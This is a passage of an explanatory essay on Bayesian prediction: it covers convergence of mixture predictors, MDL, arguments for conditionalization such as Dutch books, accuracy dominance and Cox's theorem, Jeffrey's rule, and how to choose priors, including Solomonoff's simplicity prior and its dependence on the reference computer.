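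Poland and Hutter (2005) show in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that, as a result, the mixture's probability for an observation is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$ times on average. With a weight of 1/1024, it is off by more than ten percentage points at most 693 times on average, however long the sequence.

We can't tell from the count when those errors will happen. Suppose a device behaves like a fair coin for a million tosses and then lands heads forever. We initially give this hypothesis a weight of 1/1024 and give the rest to the hypothesis that the device is always fair. The first million tosses don't favor either hypothesis, since both give them the same probability. The mixture assigns the correct probabilities to those tosses, but at toss 1,000,001 it still puts the chance of heads at about 1/2. Only after ten more heads in a row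 do the two hypotheses have about equal weight.

A guarantee that holds "with probability one" still allows misleading runs of observations. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row once in 1,024 attempts on average, and Legg's mixture will then assign 99.9% probability to the coin being two-headed. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies such runs using a fair coin and a sequence of nothing but ones. As the run gets longer, the mixture gives more weight to the all-ones sequence and its next prediction moves further from 1/2, so the cumulative error grows roughly with the square of the run's length. The average error stays small because the probability of a run falls exponentially with its length.

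The theorem is about predictions, and the true hypothesis need not end up with all the weight. For example, a coin might be either fair or a trick coin that always lands heads on the first toss and is fair afterward. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight and the first toss is heads, the trick coin's weight rises to 2/3 and stays there. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for every later toss, so later tosses can't change the weights, and predictions about them are the same whichever hypothesis is true.

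Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, proves that a false hypothesis can keep its weight only if its predictions become nearly the same as those of the true hypothesis. The proof takes the probability that the false hypothesis gives to all the data so far and divides it by the probability that the true hypothesis gives to them. If the data come from the true hypothesis, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation equals its present value. This makes the ratio a martingale, and a martingale that is never negative converges to a limit with probability one. If the limit is zero, the false hypothesis loses all its weight. If the limit is above zero, the ratio's changes must shrink toward zero, which can only happen if both hypotheses give nearly the same probability to what comes next. That is good enough for forecasting, but it may not satisfy a scientist who wants to know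 which mechanism is at work.

The convergence also applies to claims about an endless series of observations, such as *all ravens are black*, which no finite number of birds can establish. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to this case. As black ravens accumulate, the mixture's probability for the claim approaches the probability that the true hypothesis gives it.

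If two people's predictions both converge to the truth, they also converge to each other. Suppose the coin is two-headed. One observer starts with Legg's equal weights, and another gives "two-headed" a weight of 1/1,000 and "fair" the rest. After 20 heads, they put the chance of another head at over 99.9999% and 99.95%, respectively. Lindley thinks this is how scientists come to agree after starting far apart, and that what looks like objectivity in science is really consensus. But *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) notes that such results only cover people whose prior probabilities are "initially sufficiently close". A third observer who is sure the coin is fair, and so gives "two-headed" a weight of zero, will still put the chance of another head at 50% however many heads come up.

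### Why not just use the most probable hypothesis?

Predicting with only the hypothesis that has the highest posterior weight takes less work than averaging over every hypothesis, but it can give much worse predictions. In Legg's example, the two-headed coin has the highest weight after a single head. It gives tails a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite if the fifth toss comes up tails. The mixture gives tails a probability of 1/34 on that toss and loses about 5 bits.

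Poland and Hutter study this shortcut for arbitrary countable classes. The most probable hypothesis is the one with the largest $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, or equivalently the smallest

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)}.$$

The first term can be read as the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and the second as the number needed to describe the data with its help. Choosing the hypothesis that minimizes the sum is called the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle. MDL's predictions also converge to the true probabilities if the truth is in the class. But the bound on their total squared error is exponentially worse, on the order of $1/w$ compared with $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture. With a weight of 1/1024, the MDL bound is roughly a thousand, up to a constant factor, while the mixture's bound is about 7.

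Poland and Hutter found cases where MDL really does this badly, even when all the hypotheses are coins with fixed biases, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the proof. A false hypothesis with a large prior weight determines the whole prediction until the evidence against it outweighs its prior advantage, and then another false one may take its place. In the mixture, the true hypothesis influences the predictions from the beginning, and the false ones lose influence gradually.

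Still, using one hypothesis at a time is often the only practical option. Poland and Hutter observe that training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with that network alone amounts to an approximate search for the MDL hypothesis. Laskey analyses an agent that can store only two hypotheses, its current one and a challenger, and keeps whichever has the higher posterior weight. If there are finitely many hypotheses and one of them is true, the agent's predictions still converge to the true probabilities as long as every hypothesis keeps being chosen as the challenger.

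This method requires the agent to keep all its past data, because it has to calculate how probable all of it is under each new challenger. Laskey also tried a version that compares the two hypotheses only on data from a recent trial period of fixed length. However long that agent runs, an unlucky stretch of data can make it abandon a good hypothesis for a bad one, although longer trial periods make this rarer.

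## Why change beliefs by this rule and not another?

Bayes' rule is a theorem, so a doctor who accepts the textbook figures for the mammogram must give cancer a probability of 7.8% *given* a positive result. Adopting 7.8% as his new probability of cancer once he sees a positive result is a further step, required by a norm that philosophers call *conditionalization*. If he accepted the arithmetic but moved to 80% on seeing the result, he would violate this norm without contradicting any theorem.

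The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides conditionalization into two steps: setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then rescaling the other probabilities by a common factor. The second step is the one that needs defending. "Cancer and positive" and "healthy and positive" both fit a positive result, so the result gives no reason to change the ratio of their probabilities, which was 0.008 to 0.095. This is plausible, but anyone who doubts it will want an argument.

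### Three bets against a doctor

The best-known argument uses bets. Lewis (2010), in *Why conditionalize?*, recalls writing it up as a course handout in 1972 because he thought it was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller then published it with his permission.

Assume that someone who gives a proposition probability $p$ will buy or sell, for $p$ euros, a ticket worth €1 if the proposition is true. The doctor has the textbook probabilities before the test and will go to 80% if it is positive. A bookmaker who knows this, and knows nothing about the patient that the doctor doesn't, offers him these trades:

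- Before the test, the doctor *sells* a ticket worth €1 if the patient has cancer and tests positive. He gives that a probability of 0.8%, so the fair price is 0.80 cents.
- Also before the test, he *buys* a ticket worth 80 cents if she tests positive. He gives that a probability of 10.3%, so the fair price is 8.24 cents.
- If the test is positive, he *buys* a ticket worth €1 if she has cancer. By then his probability is 80%, so he pays 80 cents.

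His gains and losses in cents are:

| | Negative | Positive, cancer | Positive, healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket sold before the test | +0.80 | −99.20 | +0.80 |
| Ticket bought before the test | −8.24 | +71.76 | +71.76 |
| Ticket bought after the test | no bet | +20.00 | −80.00 |
| Total | −7.44 | −7.44 | −7.44 |

After a positive result, the payout from the second ticket covers the price of the third, and if the patient has cancer, the payout from the third covers what he owes on the first. He received 0.80 cents at the start and paid 8.24, so he loses 7.44 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. This one is *diachronic* because the last bet cannot take place at the same time as the others, as Talbott (2008) notes of a similar example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*.

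For a planned posterior $q$, the loss per euro is $P(E)\,(q - P(h \mid E))$. If $q$ is too low, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. If $q$ is 7.8%, the second ticket costs 0.80 cents and the loss disappears. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives a theorem that no set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose fixed updating rule conditionalizes, but some set can if the rule doesn't.

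The imaginary bookmaker's bets reveal a conflict in how the doctor values things, and the conflict exists even if he refuses to bet. Refusing can be right, as it is for a person the encyclopedia mentions who hates the anxiety of gambling and turns down even good bets. Before the test, "€1 if cancer and positive" is worth 0.80 cents to the doctor and "80 cents if positive" is worth 8.24 cents. His plan amounts to giving up the second in return for the first, which is a bad trade by his own standards.

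A more serious worry is that the same kind of argument also supports a principle with convincing counterexamples. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses this principle, called the Reflection Principle, which says that people should now trust whatever probabilities they expect to have later. But someone who knows that a drug will make her certain tonight that she can fly should not be confident of it this afternoon. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the diachronic Dutch books that reveal irrationality from those that don't, but the paper argues that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. A sure loss over time is therefore not always a sign of irrationality, and the argument for conditionalization needs a further reason to treat it as one in this case.

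### Which plan is more accurate?

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, leave money out of it and ask which way of updating can be expected to bring beliefs closest to the truth. Score a probability $x$ for cancer by its squared error, which is $(1-x)^2$ if the patient has cancer and $x^2$ if she doesn't. If the probability of cancer given the evidence is $p$, the expected error is

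$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = p$. After a positive mammogram, $p$ is 0.078. The expected error of answering 7.8% is about 0.07, and that of answering 80% is about 0.59.

The comparison looks even worse for the doctor when it is made before the test. If he plans to conditionalize on either result, his expected error is 0.0094. If he plans to ignore the result and stay at 1%, it is 0.0099. If he plans to go to 80% after a positive result and conditionalize after a negative one, it is 0.063, so by his own probabilities he would do better not to look at the result.

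Greaves and Wallace prove that conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy, given certain conditions on how accuracy is measured. The important condition is that the measure be *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone with coherent probabilities expects those probabilities to score better than any others. Squared error and log loss both qualify. Absolute distance from the truth doesn't, because under that measure someone whose probability for cancer is 7.8% would expect to score best by reporting zero. A critic can therefore ask whether requiring a strictly proper measure already assumes the conclusion.

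Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, raise a different objection. The expectation uses the doctor's own prior probabilities, and an act with low expected value, such as buying a lottery ticket, can be unwise without being inconsistent, and sometimes it pays off. In their stronger argument, they score the prior probabilities and the updating plan together and look for an alternative that does better *whatever happens*.

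In a small version of their argument, we score three of the doctor's probabilities by squared error: his prior probability that the patient tests positive, his prior probability that the patient has cancer and tests positive, and the probability he plans to give cancer after a positive result. We score the third only if the result is positive.

| | Positive, cancer | Positive, healthy | Negative |
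| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor: 10.3%, 0.8%, then 80% | 1.829 | 1.445 | 0.0107 |
| Alternative: 7%, 5.25%, then 75% | 1.825 | 1.430 | 0.0077 |

The alternative has a lower total error in every column, and it follows Bayes' rule, since 5.25/7 is 75%. Pettigrew and Briggs prove that such an alternative exists for every pair of prior and plan that violates conditionalization, if the error measure is strictly proper, continuous and additive over propositions and times.

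They also claimed that no pair obeying the rule has such a rival. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gives a counterexample. If the prior gives some possible evidence a probability of zero, conditionalization allows any response to it, and a foolish response can make the whole plan worse than another. Nielsen also proves corrected theorems that still support a dominance argument, so the counterexample weakens the case only slightly.

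The winning alternative in the table keeps most of the jump to 80% and mainly changes the prior. The argument shows that the doctor's prior and plan are inconsistent, but he could fix this by deciding that cancer is much more common than he thought. The argument supports 7.8% only if he has good reason to keep his 1% prior.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox took another route in 1946, with neither bets nor scores. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, states the idea precisely. Let $\mathrm{Bel}(V \mid U)$ be a real number for how strongly someone believes $V$ on the supposition that $U$ is true. It need not be a probability. Suppose there are functions $S$ and $F$ such that

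$$\mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } V \mid U) = S\big(\mathrm{Bel}(V \mid U)\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Bel}(V \text{ and } V' \mid U) = F\big(\mathrm{Bel}(V' \mid V \text{ and } U),\ \mathrm{Bel}(V \mid U)\big).$$

So belief in a proposition fixes belief in its negation, and belief in "cancer and positive" depends only on belief in cancer and belief in a positive result given cancer. For probabilities, $S(x) = 1 - x$ and $F(x, y) = xy$. Cox concludes that, given some further assumptions, $\mathrm{Bel}$ must be probability, possibly on a different scale such as odds. Bayes' rule then follows from the product rule for "and".

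Most of the work goes into showing that $F$ has to be multiplication in disguise. Someone can build up her belief in a chain of three propositions by combining the first two and then adding the third, or by combining the last two first. The answers must agree, so

$$F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).$$

Cox showed that any sufficiently smooth $F$ with this property is multiplication after a change of scale. But the reasoning establishes the equation only for values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that occur among the person's beliefs, and with finitely many possibilities there are only finitely many such values. Halpern constructed a finite example in which $S$ and $F$ are smooth but $\mathrm{Bel}$ is not probability on any scale.

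The logician Jeff Paris repaired the proof by assuming, in effect, that the values come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers between 0 and 1, which requires infinitely many possibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that such a theorem doesn't apply even to a roll of two dice. They instead require that the same rules keep working if the event might be repeated. Halpern considers a similar fix, adding irrelevant coin tosses to a finite problem, but objects that it requires beliefs about events nobody was interested in. That requirement seems tolerable. The assumption that every belief is a single real number is harder to accept, because it means that a person can always compare her confidence in any two propositions, however unrelated. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence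 (Part I)* (2026) still cites the theorem as a reason to use probability in AI, provided one accepts its assumptions.

Even a flawless version of this argument would only cover belief on a supposition. To turn it into a rule for changing beliefs, the physicist E. T. Jaynes added that a reasoner must use everything she knows, and that the same knowledge must always lead to the same probabilities. Once the doctor knows the test is positive, his belief in cancer must then be $\mathrm{Bel}(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive})$. The obligation to update this way comes from Jaynes's extra requirement, which someone who claims the right to change her mind without new evidence would reject.

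### Does a good plan have to be carried out?

The betting and accuracy arguments have a similar gap. They apply to the plan the doctor makes before the test, but conditionalization is usually understood to be about what he believes afterward. Pettigrew and Briggs compare him to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. She would certainly have been better off doing neither, but she may just have changed her mind, which isn't irrational. The doctor might likewise decide, after seeing the result, that his original 1% was a mistake. To show that he must still raise it to 7.8%, we have to add the premise that people should stick to their plans when nothing unforeseen has happened.

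The arguments also assume that the plan allows only one response to each result. Pettigrew's example is a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She gives 60% to Panama City and 20% to Pensacola, both in Florida, and the remaining 20% to two towns elsewhere. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization requires 75% and 25%. Suppose her rule instead permits either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, and is equally loose about the other two towns. The permitted answers average out to her prior, and no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss. By the same reasoning, no bookmaker can guarantee the doctor a loss for answering 80% if his rule would also have allowed a suitably low answer. Without the assumption of one response per result, the Dutch book argument requires only that people become certain of what they learn. The accuracy arguments can establish more, but only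 if a loose rule's score is the average over the responses it permits.

Finally, the standard arguments rest on the assumption that whatever someone becomes certain of is true, as Pettigrew (2020) notes, crediting Michael Rescorla. Suppose the doctor misreads a negative result as positive and the patient does have cancer. The doctor buys the third ticket, which pays, and ends up 12.56 cents ahead, so his loss was not guaranteed. Rescorla has constructed a Dutch book argument that works without this assumption, and Pettigrew extends both that argument and the accuracy-dominance argument.

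### When the evidence is uncertain

Conditionalization assumes that people learn some proposition for certain, and often they don't. Richard Jeffrey's example is a gambler who looks at a cloudy sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. This should affect her confidence in Mudrunner, a horse that does well in mud. *Jeffrey's rule* covers such cases. If experience moves the probability of $E$ to $e$, then

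$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = e\,P(h \mid E) + (1-e)\,P(h \mid \text{not } E).$$

If the doctor hears the mammogram result over a bad telephone line and is 70% sure that it was "positive", his probability for cancer should be $0.7 \times 7.8\% + 0.3 \times 0.22\%$, or 5.5%. If he is certain that it was "positive", then $e = 1$ and the formula is ordinary conditionalization.

Jonathan Weisberg found a case in which Jeffrey's rule gives the wrong answer. Someone glances at a jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is tricky, her confidence should fall. But before the glance she treated the bean's colour and the lighting as independent, and Jeffrey's rule keeps them independent because it leaves all probabilities conditional on "red" and "not red" unchanged. Learning about the lighting therefore doesn't change her confidence. She could instead conditionalize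 on "the bean *looks* red", which is more probable for a bean of another colour when the lighting is tricky. But then she needs a prior probability for every way that things might look to her, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

### Old evidence and new theories

In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory. Yet he was already certain of the observations, $E$, and if $P(E) = 1$, then $P(h \mid E) = P(h)$ for any hypothesis $h$, so conditionalizing on $E$ can't explain why his confidence rose.

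The usual reply is that Einstein learned that his theory *implies* the old observations, and could conditionalize on this. But the implication is a logical truth, and the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of one from the start, so the reply needs a version of those laws for people who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. The reply also doesn't help with a case from the philosopher John Earman. A physics student first hears of general relativity by learning that it explains Mercury's orbit. Her confidence in Newton's theory drops, but she never had the new theory in mind while being unsure of the implication.

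If the student gave the theory a weight of zero until she heard of it, Bayes' rule could never raise that weight. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose that people keep the *ratios* between the weights of the hypotheses they already had. If two old theories stood at 1:2 and a new one is added, the ratios become $1:2:x$, and the share of the first old theory falls from $1/3$ to $1/(3+x)$. These shares are conditional on one of the theories under consideration being true. Earman objects that decisions require unconditional probabilities, though some decision theorists reply that people always decide using simplifying assumptions like this one. The proposal explains why the student's confidence in Newton falls, but not how far, because that depends on $x$, which the old ratios don't determine.

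## Where do the starting weights come from?

The doctor's prior weight of 1% was a measured frequency, because screening programmes had counted cancers. Even a measured frequency depends on whom you count, and Hutter notes in *Information Theory & Kolmogorov Complexity* that no other patient is comparable once a doctor considers everything he knows about his own. The physics student has a harder problem, because she has no frequency to look up for a theory she has just heard of. To measure one for general relativity, she would need a sample of universes and a count of those in which the theory is true.

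### Equal weights and the sunrise

If nothing favours one hypothesis over another, it seems fair to give them all the same weight. This is the *principle of indifference*. It gave each hypothesis a weight of 1/3 for the coin that might be two-headed, fair or two-tailed. For a coin whose chance of heads, $\theta$, could be any number from 0 to 1, Bayes spread the weight evenly over the interval.

Laplace then asked how probable another head is after $n$ heads in $n$ tosses. A coin with bias $\theta$ gives $n$ heads a probability of $\theta^n$, and the average over all biases is

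$$\int_0^1 \theta^n \, d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

(This also works without calculus. Pick $n+1$ numbers at random between 0 and 1, let the first be the bias, and count each of the others as a head if it is smaller than the first. You get $n$ heads exactly when the first number is the largest, and the chance of that is $1/(n+1)$.) The probability of one more head is the average for $n+1$ heads divided by the average for $n$:

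$$\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After four heads this gives 5/6, whereas the mixture of three coins gave 33/34. With $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the same method gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. Hutter likes the rule because its estimates stay close to the observed frequency without ever reaching certainty, but he doubts that sunrises resemble independent coin tosses.

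The rule works badly for universal claims. Suppose an ornithologist has seen $n$ ravens, all black. By Laplace's reasoning, the probability that the next $k$ are also black is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. If the supply of ravens is endless, "all ravens are black" has a probability of zero however many she has seen. If there are a million ravens and she has seen 10,000, she should be only 1% confident that the rest are black. This happens because "exactly 100% black" is a single point on the interval, and an even spread puts no weight on single points.

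Hutter's remedy is to put half the weight on exactly 100% and spread the other half evenly over all values. After $n$ black ravens, the claim that all ravens are black has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 99.99% after 10,000. This solves the problem, but the starting weights no longer treat all values of $\theta$ equally. A fair coin has $\theta = 1/2$ and a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, so these values should presumably get extra weight too, and someone has to decide which others should.

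### Equal in what respect?

An infinite list of hypotheses can't have equal weights that add up to 1. If each gets the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. When the hypotheses fill an interval, we can spread the weight evenly by length, but the weights then depend on which quantity we measure along the interval.

Hutter shows this by switching from $\theta$ to $\sqrt{\theta}$. Both are natural choices for a machine that tosses the same coin twice and lights a lamp if both tosses are heads. If $\theta$ is the lamp's chance of lighting, $\sqrt{\theta}$ is the coin's chance of heads. Two people who both claim to know nothing about this machine can still disagree about how likely the lamp is to light. One spreads her weight evenly over the coin's chance of heads, $p$, and gets $\int_0^1 p^2\, dp = 1/3$. The other spreads her weight evenly over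 the lamp's chance of lighting and gets 1/2.

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys found a way to spread the weight that gives consistent answers under such changes. For a coin, the weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1, and after four heads the probability of a fifth is 90%. But the answers still change under *regrouping*. The even spread and Jeffreys's prior both give the first raven a 1/2 chance of being black if we sort ravens into black and not black, but a 1/3 chance if we sort them into black, white and coloured. Hutter notes that only one prior in the standard family satisfies symmetry under every grouping, and with that prior, seeing a single black raven makes it certain that the next one will be black.

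Giving equal weight to every sequence of observations instead would make learning impossible. There are $2^n$ binary sequences of length $n$, so each would get a probability of $2^{-n}$. The next bit would then have a probability of $2^{-(n+1)}/2^{-n} = 1/2$ whatever came before, even a million 1s. Equal weight on all sequences is the same as being certain that the bits are tosses of a fair coin, and Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1.

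The same assumption underlies the *no-free-lunch* theorems. Suppose a rule for guessing the next bit is tried on all eight sequences of three bits. It gets all three bits right on one sequence, two bits right on three sequences, one bit right on three sequences, and no bits right on one. Every other rule has the same record, because each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs on one sequence. So if all sequences count equally, guessing "same as last time" is no better than guessing the opposite. David Wolpert and William Macready proved well-known theorems of this kind for optimization in 1997. Hutter calls it a myth that such theorems rule out a general method of learning, since that conclusion depends on weighting all sequences equally, and anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow already gives some sequences more weight than others.

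### Weights as personal opinion

There may be no correct prior. On a view that Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, people must keep their degrees of belief consistent with the laws of probability and update them by conditionalization, but the starting weights are otherwise up to them. A prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, which have no absolute justification.

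Shared data tend to bring people into agreement, as with the two observers of the two-headed coin, and this keeps the choice of starting weights from making science a matter of taste. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the condition from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Roughly, two people can each be certain that their forecasts will converge if they agree beforehand about which events have probability zero.

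This condition is easy to fail. Suppose Ann and Bob can't see a coin but hear someone report each toss. Both think the coin is equally likely to have a 75% or a 25% chance of landing heads. Ann is certain that the reporter is truthful, and Bob is certain that she swaps heads and tails. After 15 reports of heads and 5 of tails, the likelihood ratio is $3^{10}$, so Ann is 99.998% sure that the coin favours heads. Bob is just as sure that it favours tails. More such reports will drive them further apart, although they always agree about what the reporter will say next. Neth discusses a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart on how shared evidence can polarise people in this way.

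People who meet the condition may still wait a long time if one of them starts with a tiny weight on the true hypothesis.

Many statisticians reject prior weights altogether. Frequentists define probability as long-run frequency, and a theory isn't true in some share of trials. They therefore regard a theory's "prior probability" as at best somebody's opinion, and don't want a scientific result to depend on it. Bayesians usually reply that methods without an explicit prior have a hidden one. For example, choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. Applied to the mammogram, this method would diagnose cancer in every woman who tests positive, because a positive result is more probable with cancer (0.80) than without it (0.096). A Bayesian using equal weights would make the same diagnosis, but would have to state the assumption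 that 50% of screened women have cancer, which a colleague could then challenge.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to assume nothing, but it doesn't refute frequentism. Some frequentist methods guarantee a maximum error rate whichever hypothesis is true, and they don't need weights to do so. A prior can also be wrong even when it is written down.

Hutter accepts subjective priors but thinks people should derive them from an objective prior. A person would make all their past experience explicit, update the objective prior on it, and use the result as their subjective prior. This leaves open which weights suit someone with no experience at all.

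### Short programs

Around 300 BC Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that is consistent with the observations. For a Bayesian this means giving every hypothesis a positive weight, since a weight of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory, is associated with William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century friar. Solomonoff combined the two by keeping all the hypotheses and giving more weight to the simple ones.

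Hutter's slides illustrate why simplicity seems relevant and why it is hard to define. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 5, or with 29 if the rule is $i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$, but hardly anyone would expect 29. The primes from 2 to 59 could continue with 61, the next prime, or with 60, because the same numbers are also the sizes of the smallest *simple groups*, objects that algebraists study. Hutter prefers 61 because primes are more familiar. But familiarity varies from person to person, so a prior based on simplicity needs a better measure.

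*Kolmogorov complexity* is an attempt at one. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run, given a suitable interpreter. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this computer print $x$ and stop. A million 1s have a low complexity, while a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. The complexity $K(h)$ of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and its weight is

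$$w_h = 2^{-K(h)}.$$

Each additional bit halves the weight, which equals the chance of producing the shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No valid program can be the beginning of another, so that the computer can detect where a program ends. One series of tosses therefore can't produce two programs, so the weights can't add up to more than one.

Here is a toy computer with only four programs. It has just observed four 1s.

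| Program | Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Likelihood | Posterior weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | always 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 91% |
| 010 | tosses of a fair coin | 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3% |
| 011 | 1 and 0 alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0% |
| 111000 | four 1s, then 0s for ever | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 6% |

The prior weights sum to 33/64 rather than one, but this doesn't matter because Bayes' rule rescales them. The probability that the fifth bit is a 1 is 93%. The hypotheses "always 1" and "four 1s, then 0s for ever" fit the data equally well, so only their prior weights can favour one over the other. Since they make opposite predictions for the fifth bit, equal prior weights would make the probability exactly 50%.

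Hutter argues that weighting by simplicity essentially settles the choice of prior. It gives positive weight to every computable value of $\theta$, including 1, 1/2 and 1/6, so the ornithologist can become confident that all ravens are black. Switching from the coin to the lamp changes each complexity by at most the few bits needed to program a square or a square root, so the weights change by only a modest factor. The physics student's starting weight for the theory depends on the theory's length, not on when she heard of it. If someone had built the theory by copying the data on Mercury's orbit into it, the program would be long and the weight small.

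He also argues that no other reasonable prior can do much better. A hypothesis of weight $w$ can beat the mixture by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits of log loss, which here is $K(h)$. Suppose a critic prefers other weights $w'$, and a program can compute them. Use them to build a code book in which hypotheses with large weights get short code words, about $\log_2(1/w'_h)$ bits long. The code book and the code word together describe $h$, so

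$$K(h) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w'_h} + K(w') + c,$$

where $K(w')$ is the length of the shortest program for the critic's weights and $c$ is a constant. If her prior takes 200 bits to describe, it can save her at most about 200 bits, however long the sequence.

### Which computer?

All these lengths depend on the computer. The standard answer is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

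$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

To prove it, take the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ and put an interpreter for $V$ in front of it. The result runs on $U$ and prints $x$, so $K_U(x)$ is at most $K_V(x)$ plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the bound in the other direction. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes the constant as the length of an interpreter written in a language such as Lisp.

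The constant is the same for all strings, so it matters less as strings get longer. But Sterkenburg points out that this is reassuring only if we choose the computers first. If we choose the string first, we can then pick computers that make the difference as large as we like. One of Hutter's exercises is to show that for every string there is a universal computer on which the string's complexity is a single bit.

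We can do the same to the toy computer. The program 0 now stands for "four 1s, then 0s forever", and a 1 followed by any old program does what that program did before. This makes every other hypothesis only one bit longer, but the probability of a fifth 1 after four 1s falls from 93% to 20%.

Hutter's defence relies on the fact that nobody would build such a computer except to make this point. Ordinary programming languages have short interpreters for one another, so he argues that we should restrict ourselves to "natural" computers. He suggests calling a system natural if its interpreter on an agreed reference machine takes less than, say, 100,000 bits. That is about 12 kilobytes, which is tiny for software, but it can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of $2^{100{,}000}$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also notes that this kind of proposal just moves the choice to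 the reference machine.

Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. He proposes lengthening the sequence by putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data before predicting. This should help in practice if the computer is reasonable to begin with, but it can't help with every computer, since someone could design one that handles all of past science normally and then makes wrong predictions tomorrow. Neth compares a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one that makes different predictions after the same run of 0s.

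Defenders of the theory can reply that the two machines' predictions will eventually converge. A second problem is that no program can compute $K$ for every string, which defenders answer by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both answers, since the approximations need not converge to each other.

According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and he thought subjectivity was both desirable and necessary. The paper itself proposes using the universe as the reference computer and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. The choice of machine matters even more for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes universal computers that make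 AIXI misbehave drastically.

### Does simplicity do the work?

Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor has much to do with the success of Solomonoff's method. Dominance guarantees good predictions in the long run, and it only requires each hypothesis to have *some* positive weight. For example, if the fifth bit is a 1, both toy computers rule out "four 1s, then 0s for ever" and make identical predictions from then on. Both learn the pattern, though the perverse computer loses 2.3 bits on that one observation and the original loses 0.1 bits.

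Sterkenburg also shows that universal predictors need not be tied to short programs. We get the same set of predictors if we feed the computer tosses of a biased coin, so that a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone, or if we start from any computable list of positive weights. Conversely, we can present any prior as a preference for simplicity by treating $\log_2(1/w)$ as the length of a description, so even the perverse toy computer's weights fit Occam's razor by its own measure of length.

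Any prior implies a weak form of Occam's razor. At most a million hypotheses can have a weight of one in a million or more, so in an infinite class nearly all the hypotheses with long programs must have tiny weights. But this doesn't determine the order of the first million, and whether we predict that 1, 2, 3, 4 continues with 5 or 29 depends on that order. Sterkenburg seems right about what the theorems prove. Hutter's case for simplicity has to rest on early predictions, where the choice of computer matters most and the long-run guarantee is little help.

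The same disagreement affects how they read the no-free-lunch theorems. Hutter avoids the conclusion that all guessing rules do equally well on average by spreading weight evenly over programs instead of sequences. A universal computer fed random bits prints regular sequences far more often than coin flips would produce them, so some rules do better than others on average. Sterkenburg replies that this doesn't exempt any method people can actually run. Every computable method has to make assumptions that suit some situations and fail in others, and he thinks examining those assumptions is more useful than trying to approximate a universal prior.

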